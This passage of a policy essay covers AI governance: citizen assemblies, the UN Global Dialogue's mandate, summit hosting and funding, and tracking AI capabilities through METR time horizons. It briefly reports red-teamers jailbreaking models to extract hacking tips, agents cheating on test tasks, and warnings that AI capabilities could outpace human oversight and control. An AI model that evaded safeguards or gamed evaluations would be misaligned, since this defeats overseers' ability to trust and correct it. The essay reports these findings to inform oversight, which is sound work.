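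Their charge of vagueness, made in early 2025, has lost some force because a finance ministry could put the food assembly's demand on subsidies into a budget. Their point about authority still stands, and evidence from elsewhere supports it. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals, and Democracy Without Borders notes that several are now law. In 2025 England's education ministry commissioned classroom discussions on AI, in which more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, reports that the results changed the government's standards for AI in schools. In both cases a government had asked the question and could act on the answer.

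The Swiss survey also suggests that people look first to their own governments. Asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 per cent of respondents chose the Swiss government, 7 per cent chose international organisations and 27 per cent didn't know. Respondents in a country with a weaker state or no AI companies nearby might answer differently.

But local assemblies can't settle everything. A town can decide whether its hospital uses a diagnostic model, but it can't make a developer in California disclose that the model failed in another country, or decide how the world should share access to computing power. Verhulst and Chwalisz partly concede this by recommending assemblies for the whole European Union, which has a legislature and a large market. They also want local and global deliberation to complement each other, so the practical dispute is about which to fund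 first.

With budgets this small, local and national assemblies should usually come first, provided they discuss the same question so that their results can be compared. A global assembly is worth its cost when the question cannot be answered locally and a body with some power over the issue has promised to reply. Incident reporting across borders could meet both conditions, but a general discussion of humanity's hopes for AI would probably meet neither.

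### Warning signs

An assembly is compromised from the start if the sponsor sets the question and members can't change it. For example, a chatbot company might ask members which safety warning they prefer without letting them say that the product shouldn't be sold to children. Outsiders can check who paid for the assembly, who wrote the question, and whether any recommendation went against the sponsor's interests. If none ever does, the assembly probably serves mainly as publicity for the sponsor.

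Heavy drop-out can look like persuasion. Suppose 100 members start out evenly split on a reporting duty, and 20 of its opponents leave because they feel that nobody is listening. Support among those who remain is now 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, a rise of 12.5 points even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should report changes only for people who answered both surveys, and say who left, at what stage and with what opinions. Payment, childcare and a reliable internet connection keep more people in than appeals to civic duty.

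The most common failing is that nobody has to respond to the proposals. The Swiss report says that its organisers will publicise the proposals and explore how future debates can use them, but it doesn't name an office that must respond or a deadline for responding. The 40 members wrote that they hoped their work would be "well received".

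## Making the process last

Nobody was obliged to respond to the 40 members of the Swiss assembly, and promises made at a global forum can easily go without follow-up too. Suppose the Global Dialogue agrees in May 2027 that developers should report serious incidents. Someone will need to check in 2029 which countries have opened a reporting office, but by then most of the diplomats who drafted the text will have moved to other posts.

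A process can survive that turnover if it has a legal basis, staff, money, a fixed calendar, a rule for choosing hosts and a routine for following up on promises. The Dialogue has a legal basis and a calendar but hardly any staff or money of its own. The AI summits have had well-resourced hosts and a lot of political attention, but no treaty or resolution requires anyone to hold the next one.

A treaty, such as the one that founded WAICO, is the strongest legal basis, because a member can leave only by formally withdrawing. But each government has to ratify it, and many never will. A General Assembly resolution covers every UN member at once, though a later Assembly can amend it. An informal series lets each host redesign the event, and it can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

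### How long the Dialogue's mandate runs

Commentators disagree on whether the Dialogue has a mandate beyond May 2027. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought it had only one meeting left, whereas the United Nations describes it as annual.

The wording of resolution 79/325 suggests that the Dialogue will continue after 2027. In paragraph 5, the UN General Assembly "decides to convene the Dialogue annually for up to two days" and sets no end date. Paragraph 6 says the Dialogue will "initially" meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, which implies that later meetings are planned. The Scientific Panel, whose members serve three-year terms, must also present its annual report at the Dialogue. If the Dialogue ended in 2027, the Panel could not present its later reports as the resolution requires.

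Paragraph 12 probably caused the confusion. It provides that the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. "May" only permits a decision, and the resolution does not end either body if the Assembly fails to take one, although one could argue that automatic continuation would need no decision. A true sunset clause would name a date on which the mandate expires unless governments renew it.

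The Dialogue and the Panel both have open-ended mandates that the Assembly can change or end, and paragraph 12 applies equally to both. The participants at Brookings also contrasted the Dialogue with the Panel, which they thought had a three-year remit, but three years is the term of the Panel's members.

The next session after New York should be in Geneva in 2028, but someone still has to choose the UN conference it will accompany.

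### What the Compact review could decide

Sources disagree on the date of the review. Brookings's briefing puts it in May 2027, alongside the New York session. The resolution puts it at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* gives the same timing. An Assembly session lasts a year, so a decision could come as late as the summer of 2028. The Assembly's president appointed the co-chairs of the first two Dialogues in October of the year before each meeting. To keep a 2028 Dialogue on schedule, the president should appoint the next co-chairs in October 2027 without waiting for the review to finish.

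Governments have at least five options at the review:

- **Take no decision.** The yearly meetings continue, and nobody reopens a text that was hard to agree. The shortage of money and staff continues as well.
- **Renew both bodies for a fixed term, say five years.** Organisers could plan ahead and would have a date by which to show results. The drawback is that diplomats would spend much of the final year arguing about renewal.
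- **Confirm them as permanent, with regular reviews.** This gives donors and staff the most security, but it is the hardest option to sell to governments that distrust UN authority over AI.
- **Change the terms.** The Assembly could lengthen the sessions, pay for work between them or create a register of promises. It could also treat the two bodies differently, for example by keeping the Panel and merging the Dialogue into another UN meeting.
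- **End one or both.**

The co-chairs' consultations on "common understandings" will inform this choice. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls the provision for these consultations the most significant change from the previous draft of the resolution. Without it, the review would have had only chairs' summaries to draw on.

The United States can't veto the outcome, because the Assembly can decide by majority vote, or by two thirds on budget questions. But it can make renewal unpleasant. At a Security Council briefing on frontier AI in September 2026, Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate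 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. This interest makes abolition unlikely, even if it doesn't amount to support for the Dialogue. The most likely result is probably renewal without new money, which would keep the meetings going but leave nobody to do the work between them.

### Calendar, hosts and secretariat

The AI summits have no resolution to settle these matters, so Velasco and colleagues compared ways to organise them. The table condenses their options.

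| | Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | Fixed rotation among core members | Predictable, with equal turns | Quality depends on whose turn it is |
| | Bids, with core members voting | Hosts have money and commitment | Favours rich countries and can cause quarrels |
| | Rotation between regions | Spreads the role around the world | Regions differ in what they can afford |
| | Joint hosts | Shares costs and brings in different views | Deadlock if the hosts disagree |
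| **Secretariat** | The host does the work | Cheap and flexible | Records and knowledge get lost |
| | Small core team kept from summit to summit | Some institutional memory, and the host keeps its influence | Needs continuing money |
| | Independent permanent body | Best continuity and neutral tracking of promises | Costly, and slow to negotiate |
| **Frequency** | Yearly, with online meetings and working groups between | Predictable and easier to organise | May react too slowly |
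| | About every six months | More contact between senior people | Tiring, and dates may shift |
| | Yearly, with one interim meeting of a core group | Combines political and technical talks | Creates two tiers of participants |

Velasco and colleagues recommend rotating the summit between regions, with countries in each region competing to host it. They would keep a small core team and hold one summit and one interim meeting a year. They would also choose each host two years ahead and have the past, present and next hosts work together in a troika, as the G20 does. In a related EU practice, three successive Council presidencies agree on a shared 18-month agenda, and each keeps its own priorities within it.

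A troika takes few resources to run and keeps someone who ran the last summit involved when the next one opens. For example, the outgoing host could give the incoming host a list of governments that had promised to set up an incident-reporting office, and the incoming host could follow up with them. However, the largest of the three countries may dominate, and a shared plan leaves each host less room to respond to new developments.

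The series already has something close to a troika, although nobody planned one. Switzerland offered in June 2025 to host the 2027 summit and began preparing with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It confirmed the offer in New Delhi in February 2026, sixteen months before its summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said there that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the two-year standard, governments should know the 2029 host by the time they meet in Geneva.

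Scheduling has gone less well. A sixteen-month gap is too long for a yearly series. An interim meeting of officials would have helped more than an earlier summit, since it could take place online and leaders would not need to attend.

Like the Dialogue, the Geneva summit will save money by being paired with another event. It will run back-to-back with AI for Good, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), so delegates make one trip instead of two. But the smaller event then depends on the larger one for its dates and rooms, and on the larger one continuing to be held.

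The secretariat is the most awkward choice. Governments usually sign a treaty first, and the organisation it creates then runs the meetings. The summits would have to reverse this order, which Velasco and colleagues expect to make the negotiations harder. The secretariat's host also matters. The OECD already supports the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member and would have reason to distrust it as a home for the summits.

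A core team does not need to be large. Six people, at an assumed CHF 200,000 each, would cost CHF 1.2 million a year, a fifth of what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. Hosts in the troika could share that cost and second some of the staff.

### Who pays

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue and the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". In practice, UN staff with other jobs do much of the work. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing offices.

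Those offices are under strain. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* describes significant job cuts across the UN and plans to move posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities under the UN80 reform programme. The UN's digital office, which is central to running both AI bodies, had only a handful of secure posts when the resolution passed.

The regular budget would be the most stable source of money because all members have to contribute, but also the hardest to obtain while the UN is laying off staff. Voluntary contributions arrive faster, but a donor can stop paying after an election or a bad quarter, and a company that pays may expect something in return. As a safeguard, the General Assembly wants voluntary contributions made public. The Global Solutions Initiative would also set clear rules for vetting donors, so that technology companies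 can't buy political influence.

The Geneva summit has a different safeguard. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and rules out any sponsor influence on the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This rule is good but hard to check from outside, because organisers may avoid topics they know would upset a sponsor without being asked. Switzerland could make the rule credible by also adopting the UN's rule and publishing each sponsor's name and payment before the programme is final.

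To limit costs, Switzerland will hold no meeting of heads of state and government at the 2027 summit, and it plans to ask companies to help pay, as Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports. Velasco and colleagues thought that leaders' involvement had encouraged companies to give priority to safety, so the summit may produce fewer commitments without it. But a summit that any middle-sized country can afford is more likely to find a host in 2029. Switzerland does have money for diplomacy in general. Dodis' *International Geneva* describes a CHF 269 million support package for the city's international organisations, about 45 times the summit's budget. The government approved it because of the organisations' financial difficulties and growing competition from other would-be hosts.

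### Four precedents

The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest match to the AI summits. President Barack Obama started them in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and leaders met every two years. Many brought "house gifts", national pledges such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium. The series ended in 2016, Obama's last full year in office. At the final summit, the participants agreed action plans for five organisations that would continue the work, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, and some governments formed a contact group so that officials would keep meeting. The AI summits should decide which body would take over each unfinished task while governments still strongly support the series.

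The Internet Governance Forum had a much less secure start. It is a yearly UN meeting without the power to make decisions, which makes it a good comparison for the Dialogue. Governments gave it a five-year mandate, then renewed it for another five years and then for ten. In December 2025, the General Assembly made it permanent as part of its review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Dialogue could therefore survive a cautious renewal in 2027, provided people find the meetings useful in the meantime.

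From 2004, the UN set up a series of temporary groups on cyber security, and governments had to negotiate a mandate for each. In 2018 Russia and the United States backed rival resolutions, which led to two groups working in parallel. In July 2025 governments agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent mechanism that holds a review conference every five years. They can now debate how the mechanism works without debating whether it should exist. The Compact review could copy that arrangement for AI.

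The G20 has lasted since 1999 without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Its troika of previous, current and next hosts works well as long as the three cooperate. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and soon afterwards it announced that it would not invite South Africa to the meetings it would host as president in 2026. This excluded the outgoing host when it should have been handing over. An AI troika needs a small staff that answers to all three hosts, so that the records are preserved even if two of them fall out.

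### Why international organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. In an older dataset of 528 organisations, the figure is 34 per cent. The study compared the organisations that had ended with those that survived, and used survival analysis to estimate how particular traits raise or lower the risk of ending at any given time.

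Organisations with global membership lasted significantly longer than regional ones, and those with several broad functions lasted longer than those with one narrow purpose. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes this to their ability to shift to other activities or rely on other regions when one part of their work collapses. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely than average to cease to exist, and security organisations were more likely. Many organisations ended during periods of war and decolonisation, but since the Cold War the main pressure seems to have been competition among a growing number of organisations.

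Most of this looks encouraging for the Dialogue, which is open to every country and covers almost every civilian use of AI, but the findings on membership and breadth are only a weak reason for optimism. The dataset includes only organisations that states founded directly and that have a permanent headquarters or secretariat. It leaves out ad hoc conferences, such as the AI summits, and bodies created by other organisations, such as the Dialogue. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research in which bodies created by other organisations died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The number of competing AI forums is another bad sign.

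Major international organisations become inactive more often than they die outright. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, by Dijkstra and Debre, found only 21 deaths since 1815. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) measured the activity of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which continue to exist but achieve little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and set policy with some independence.

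That result is a correlation, and causation may run both ways, since good people prefer to work for lively organisations. It is still directly relevant to the Dialogue, which borrows its staff from other UN offices. The Dialogue is much less likely to be abolished than to become a zombie that meets every year because the resolution requires it to.

American disengagement may do less damage than many fear. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which uses data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that one member's departure may not affect an organisation's lifespan, while several departures raise the risk of its death. When a region's dominant power left, the remaining members sometimes made reforms that strengthened the organisation. The organisers should therefore worry most about a group of American allies leaving together.

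### Whether companies and governments kept their pledges

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 with a published framework by the spring of 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. Those 12 are 60 per cent of the signatories and include most of the best-known American developers, which is a fairly good result for a voluntary promise with no penalty. Work on the frameworks also continued, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025.

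The quality of the frameworks is much less impressive. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the others' frameworks would score 52 per cent. The criteria go beyond what the companies had promised, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge. But most frameworks also failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development. This omission is close to the core of the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them.

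Governments did worse on their own main promise from Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement set none. Governments did keep the promises they had assigned to a particular institution. Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes, and the scientists commissioned at Bletchley delivered their reports. These cases are too few to prove anything, but promises seem to last longer when someone is paid to carry them out by a deadline.

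When people disagree about whether a company has kept its commitments, nobody has the job of deciding. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. The company replied that it was honouring them. There was no secretariat to compare its conduct with the text of the commitments, so the argument stopped without being resolved.

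There are three practical ways to follow up on pledges. Companies and governments can report on themselves, which costs little but produces flattering accounts. A secretariat can keep a public register, which is more neutral but requires staff and a willingness to record failures. Outsiders can score the pledges, as the University of Toronto has long done for the G7 and G20. The AI summits could start with the third method immediately by publishing all pledges in one table that lists the promised action, the date and the person responsible, with a final column for researchers' scores.

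### The case against permanence

Some governments will object in 2027 that permanent bodies outlive their usefulness. Gray's zombie organisations are good evidence for this, as is an old observation from research on organisations, summarised by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, that staff who have finished their original task look for new ones to justify their jobs. A useless Dialogue would also do some harm, because ministers could cite their attendance as proof that they were dealing with AI.

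Inactive bodies are occasionally worth keeping, though. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, gives the example of the organisation that the United States created in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan in Europe. By the late 1950s the aid had run out, talks on a free trade area had failed, and members kept meeting but achieved little. Anyone judging by results would have closed it, but the members used the meetings to renegotiate its purpose, and in 1961 it became the OECD. One revival doesn't justify keeping every dormant committee, but a forum that costs little and has every country on its mailing list could be valuable after a serious AI accident, when there would be no time to found a new one.

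A stronger reply to the objection is that renewal can depend on performance, but it is hard to decide who should judge it. Lall argues in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) that the most serious threat to performance comes from governments pursuing narrow political interests. If those governments also run the assessment, they may punish the Dialogue for doing its job, such as when it publishes a list of broken pledges. Simple targets are also easy to game. If renewal depended on the number of commitments, organisers would collect many worthless ones.

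The best compromise is an open-ended mandate, with an outside assessor reviewing the Dialogue every five years against a few tests that the Assembly sets in advance. For incident reporting, the assessor could ask how many countries use a common format, and whether any of them changed its rules because of something it learned at the Dialogue. If the Dialogue fails the tests, it should be redesigned first, and closed only if the next review finds no improvement.

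### Early signs of decline

Gray's 2026 brief offers a simple way to notice a body's decline before a review is due. Observers track its meetings and its output separately and compare both with its own past record. If both hold steady or grow, the body is healthy. If meetings continue while output falls, it is probably stagnating, but it may be preparing a reform, so observers should wait more than one cycle before deciding. If both fall over several years, it is in decline.

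For the Dialogue and the summits, these signs should appear early:

- **More junior delegations.** Record the rank of each country's head of delegation every time. Geneva 2027 needs special care, because Switzerland has dropped the leaders' meeting to save money, so lower ranks there would not show that interest has fallen.
- **Late choice of host.** Less than a year's notice leaves little time to raise money or negotiate a text. A summit with no volunteer a year ahead is in serious trouble.
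- **Unreported pledges.** Count the promises from the last meeting on which nobody has published anything by the next. A rising share is worse than a few admitted failures.
- **Late documents.** The co-chairs took two months to publish their summary of the first Dialogue. If the next one takes four, governments will have even less time to act on it.

The remedy depends on whether the process lacks political will or capacity. If ministers keep coming but the papers arrive late and nobody tracks the pledges, it probably needs more staff. If the papers arrive on time but ministers stay away, extra staff won't help, and the organisers should ask the missing governments what subject would bring them back.

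## Tracking what AI systems can do

Even a forum with a secure mandate, a good secretariat and a host for 2029 can waste its meetings on AI systems that companies have already replaced. To keep up, delegates need regular evidence on what AI systems can do, how well their safeguards work, how people use them, what goes wrong, and who has the computing power to build them.

### Where the evidence comes from

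The best-known running measure of capabilities is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI agent fails at it more often than not. (An agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself.)

The best public source on safeguards is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose experts try to get round a model's safety rules and time how long it takes. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on almost any forbidden request, took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the experts still got past every system they tested. More recently, they got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give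 hacking tips after about six hours of work, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which would deter a casual user but hardly a criminal group.

How people use AI is harder to track, because companies hold the records. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the number of weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion, with the Global South far behind the North. To avoid relying on company records, the AI Security Institute studied 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, though these are only an indirect guide to what people do with agents.

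The Panel's figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power match those that Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated in 2025 from public information. Epoch estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the true shares could be quite different. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five American companies hold about 70 per cent of AI computing power.

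| What to follow | Main source | How people produce it | How often | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | METR | Run AI agents on tasks of known length | After some model releases | Results are public, some tasks are private |
| Safeguards | AI Security Institute | Try to break them and record the time | Occasional reports | Summaries are public, companies get the details |
| Use | Scientific Panel | Collect surveys and company figures | Yearly, with updates | The summary is public, companies keep the records |
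| Incidents | OECD incident monitor | Search news reports with software | Continuously | Everyone |
| Computing power | Epoch AI | Collect public information on large computing sites | Irregularly | Everyone |

The table has no row for systems that companies use internally but have not released. No public source covers these systems regularly, although they may be the most important to watch.

### How to measure a time horizon

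METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It takes four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt each task as fast as they can. Most are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
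2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, six times each, generally with the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores.
3. Analysts fit a curve to the results. One way to write it is *P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fit supplies *h* and *k*, and a larger *k* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.
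4. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The agent usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

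Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figure of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and scored about 12 hours. The latest figure, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in March 2026, is at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR added it to its public page on 8 May. Metavert checked the page on 6 October and found no later update, so the page had no figures for models released in the previous five months.

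METR doesn't promise complete coverage. It has limited staff and often prioritizes models whose autonomy might be dangerous. That is sensible for a small non-profit, but a global forum needs someone whose job is to measure every leading model on a fixed schedule.

### Arguments about the figure

A success rate of 50 per cent sounds low, and the horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. The curve also gives horizons for other rates, such as *h*/4^(1/*k*) for 80 per cent and *h*/99^(1/*k*) for 99 per cent. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 0.87, the horizon falls to about three and a quarter hours at 80 per cent and to five minutes at 99 per cent. These are close to the numbers people quoted for Mythos Preview in an exchange that thezvi reproduces in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. In that exchange, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, argued that METR's test reaches its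 limit only because it accepts so many failures.

METR replies that a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The right success rate depends on who is using the system. A hospital can't use an agent that fails half the time, but an intruder can often run one repeatedly until it gets in, although GPT-5's record suggests that retrying doesn't help on about a third of tasks.

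A more serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from most real work. They are self-contained and software can mark the answers, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR doesn't claim that, and a forum that quotes the figure should always name the kind of work it covers.

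The long tasks are also few and poorly measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. These long tasks affect the newest models' scores the most.

Another objection applies to almost every AI test. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small step on the scale may be a huge step in practice, and a large one may matter little. The time horizon partly avoids this problem because it is measured in hours of human work, which mean something outside the test. But going from one hour to two may be much easier, or much harder, than going from 16 to 32. It is safer to treat the horizon as a fairly good measure of how fast AI is improving at one type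 of work than as a measure of how powerful AI is.

### Why fixed tests wear out

A fixed test stops being useful when the best models pass nearly all of it. The remaining failures then come mostly from odd or faulty tasks, and models with very different abilities get similar scores. Analysts also can't directly measure an agent's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, if it still succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks. That length lies beyond the data, so they have to guess it.

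At the end of January 2026, METR enlarged its set of test tasks by a third and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, partly to delay saturation. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Longer tasks are the obvious fix, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled labour, and the set needs dozens of such tasks. Governments could share that cost fairly easily. They should also keep some tasks secret, because a developer that has seen a task can train a model on it. Before replacing an old test, they should run it alongside the new one for a while so that the trend can be continued.

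### How much changes between meetings

The Scientific Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months.

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 months (between the first two Dialogues) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
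| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 36 months (a Panel member's term) | 35 times | 512 times |

These numbers extrapolate a trend in one kind of task, and the trend may not continue. Over three years, the gap between 35-fold and 512-fold growth is too wide for either figure to be a sound basis for planning. Starting from 16 hours, 35-fold growth gives tasks of about 14 working weeks, and 512-fold growth gives tasks of about four working years, which are too long to time people on.

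Recent evidence points to the faster end. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the AI Security Institute found a doubling time of eight months for cybersecurity tasks, that this had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. One forecaster's median guess for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours so early in the year that the forecaster decided the guess had been too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

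A yearly report is therefore too infrequent to track capabilities. If delegates want the measured task length to no more than double between reports, they need a report every four months at the faster rate. Delays before publication matter too, since a chapter finished four months before it appears may already be one doubling out of date. The Panel plans to update its report during the year and to add short briefs on particular subjects. It could use those updates to publish a two-page table of capabilities, with error ranges, every three months, and keep subjects that change more slowly, such as jobs and education, in the yearly report.

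Dangerous abilities also spread on a similar timescale. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the AI Security Institute found that recent ones perform about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. By the time a government learns of a new hacking ability from an annual report, criminals may already have it.

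### The evidence inside companies

METR's public page covers only public models. To learn about the rest, METR spent 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, though with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them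 about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves much less weight than the scores because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, so outsiders would have missed them even if they had tested every public model on the day it came out.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check the central estimate.

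The outside check was still useful, because a government relying only on the company's own account would have been too reassured. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

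Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. The company refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head for Britain and Ireland, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's concerns about disclosure were a reason not to publish the material, and asked to see it in confidence by 11 December.

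Anthropic's worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help every competitor, including careless ones. But Byrne is right that this is a much stronger argument against publication than against confidential disclosure, provided his committee can keep the information secret. If a national parliament has this much trouble getting such information, the Scientific Panel will probably have more.

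Governments with their own experts are in a better position, but they too must ask others to trust them. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reports. It also warned that signs of self-improvement, where AI systems build better ones without human involvement, may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A company's own employees would be the first to see those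 signs.

### Government institutes and their network

About a dozen governments have set up bodies to test AI models. Britain's is among the largest, with roughly 100 staff and £360 million of public money. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), expected only about $10 million for 2026. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence what the center publishes, other governments will have good reason to discount its findings.

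In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched a network of these institutes. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work better, since the members mainly compare methods and test models together. Britain said in April that it would use the institutes' July meeting to publish advice on evaluating models.

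China and India have formed similar institutes, but neither they nor any Latin American country were among the network's founders. This limits the network's usefulness as a source for a global forum. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a Chinese institute could help test them. A modest first step would be to invite non-members to run the same tests separately and compare results, which wouldn't require anyone to share models or secrets.

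### Counting incidents

Tests can only find the problems that testers think of, so a forum also needs to know what goes wrong in practice. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or a breach of rights, and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. Its public monitor finds both by searching the news. This is cheap and covers many countries, but the count depends on what journalists cover. A faulty welfare system in a country with little independent press may never appear, and one strange chatbot story can produce hundreds of articles.

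Direct reports would fill part of the gap. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for them with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. A country about to write its own form could adopt this one instead.

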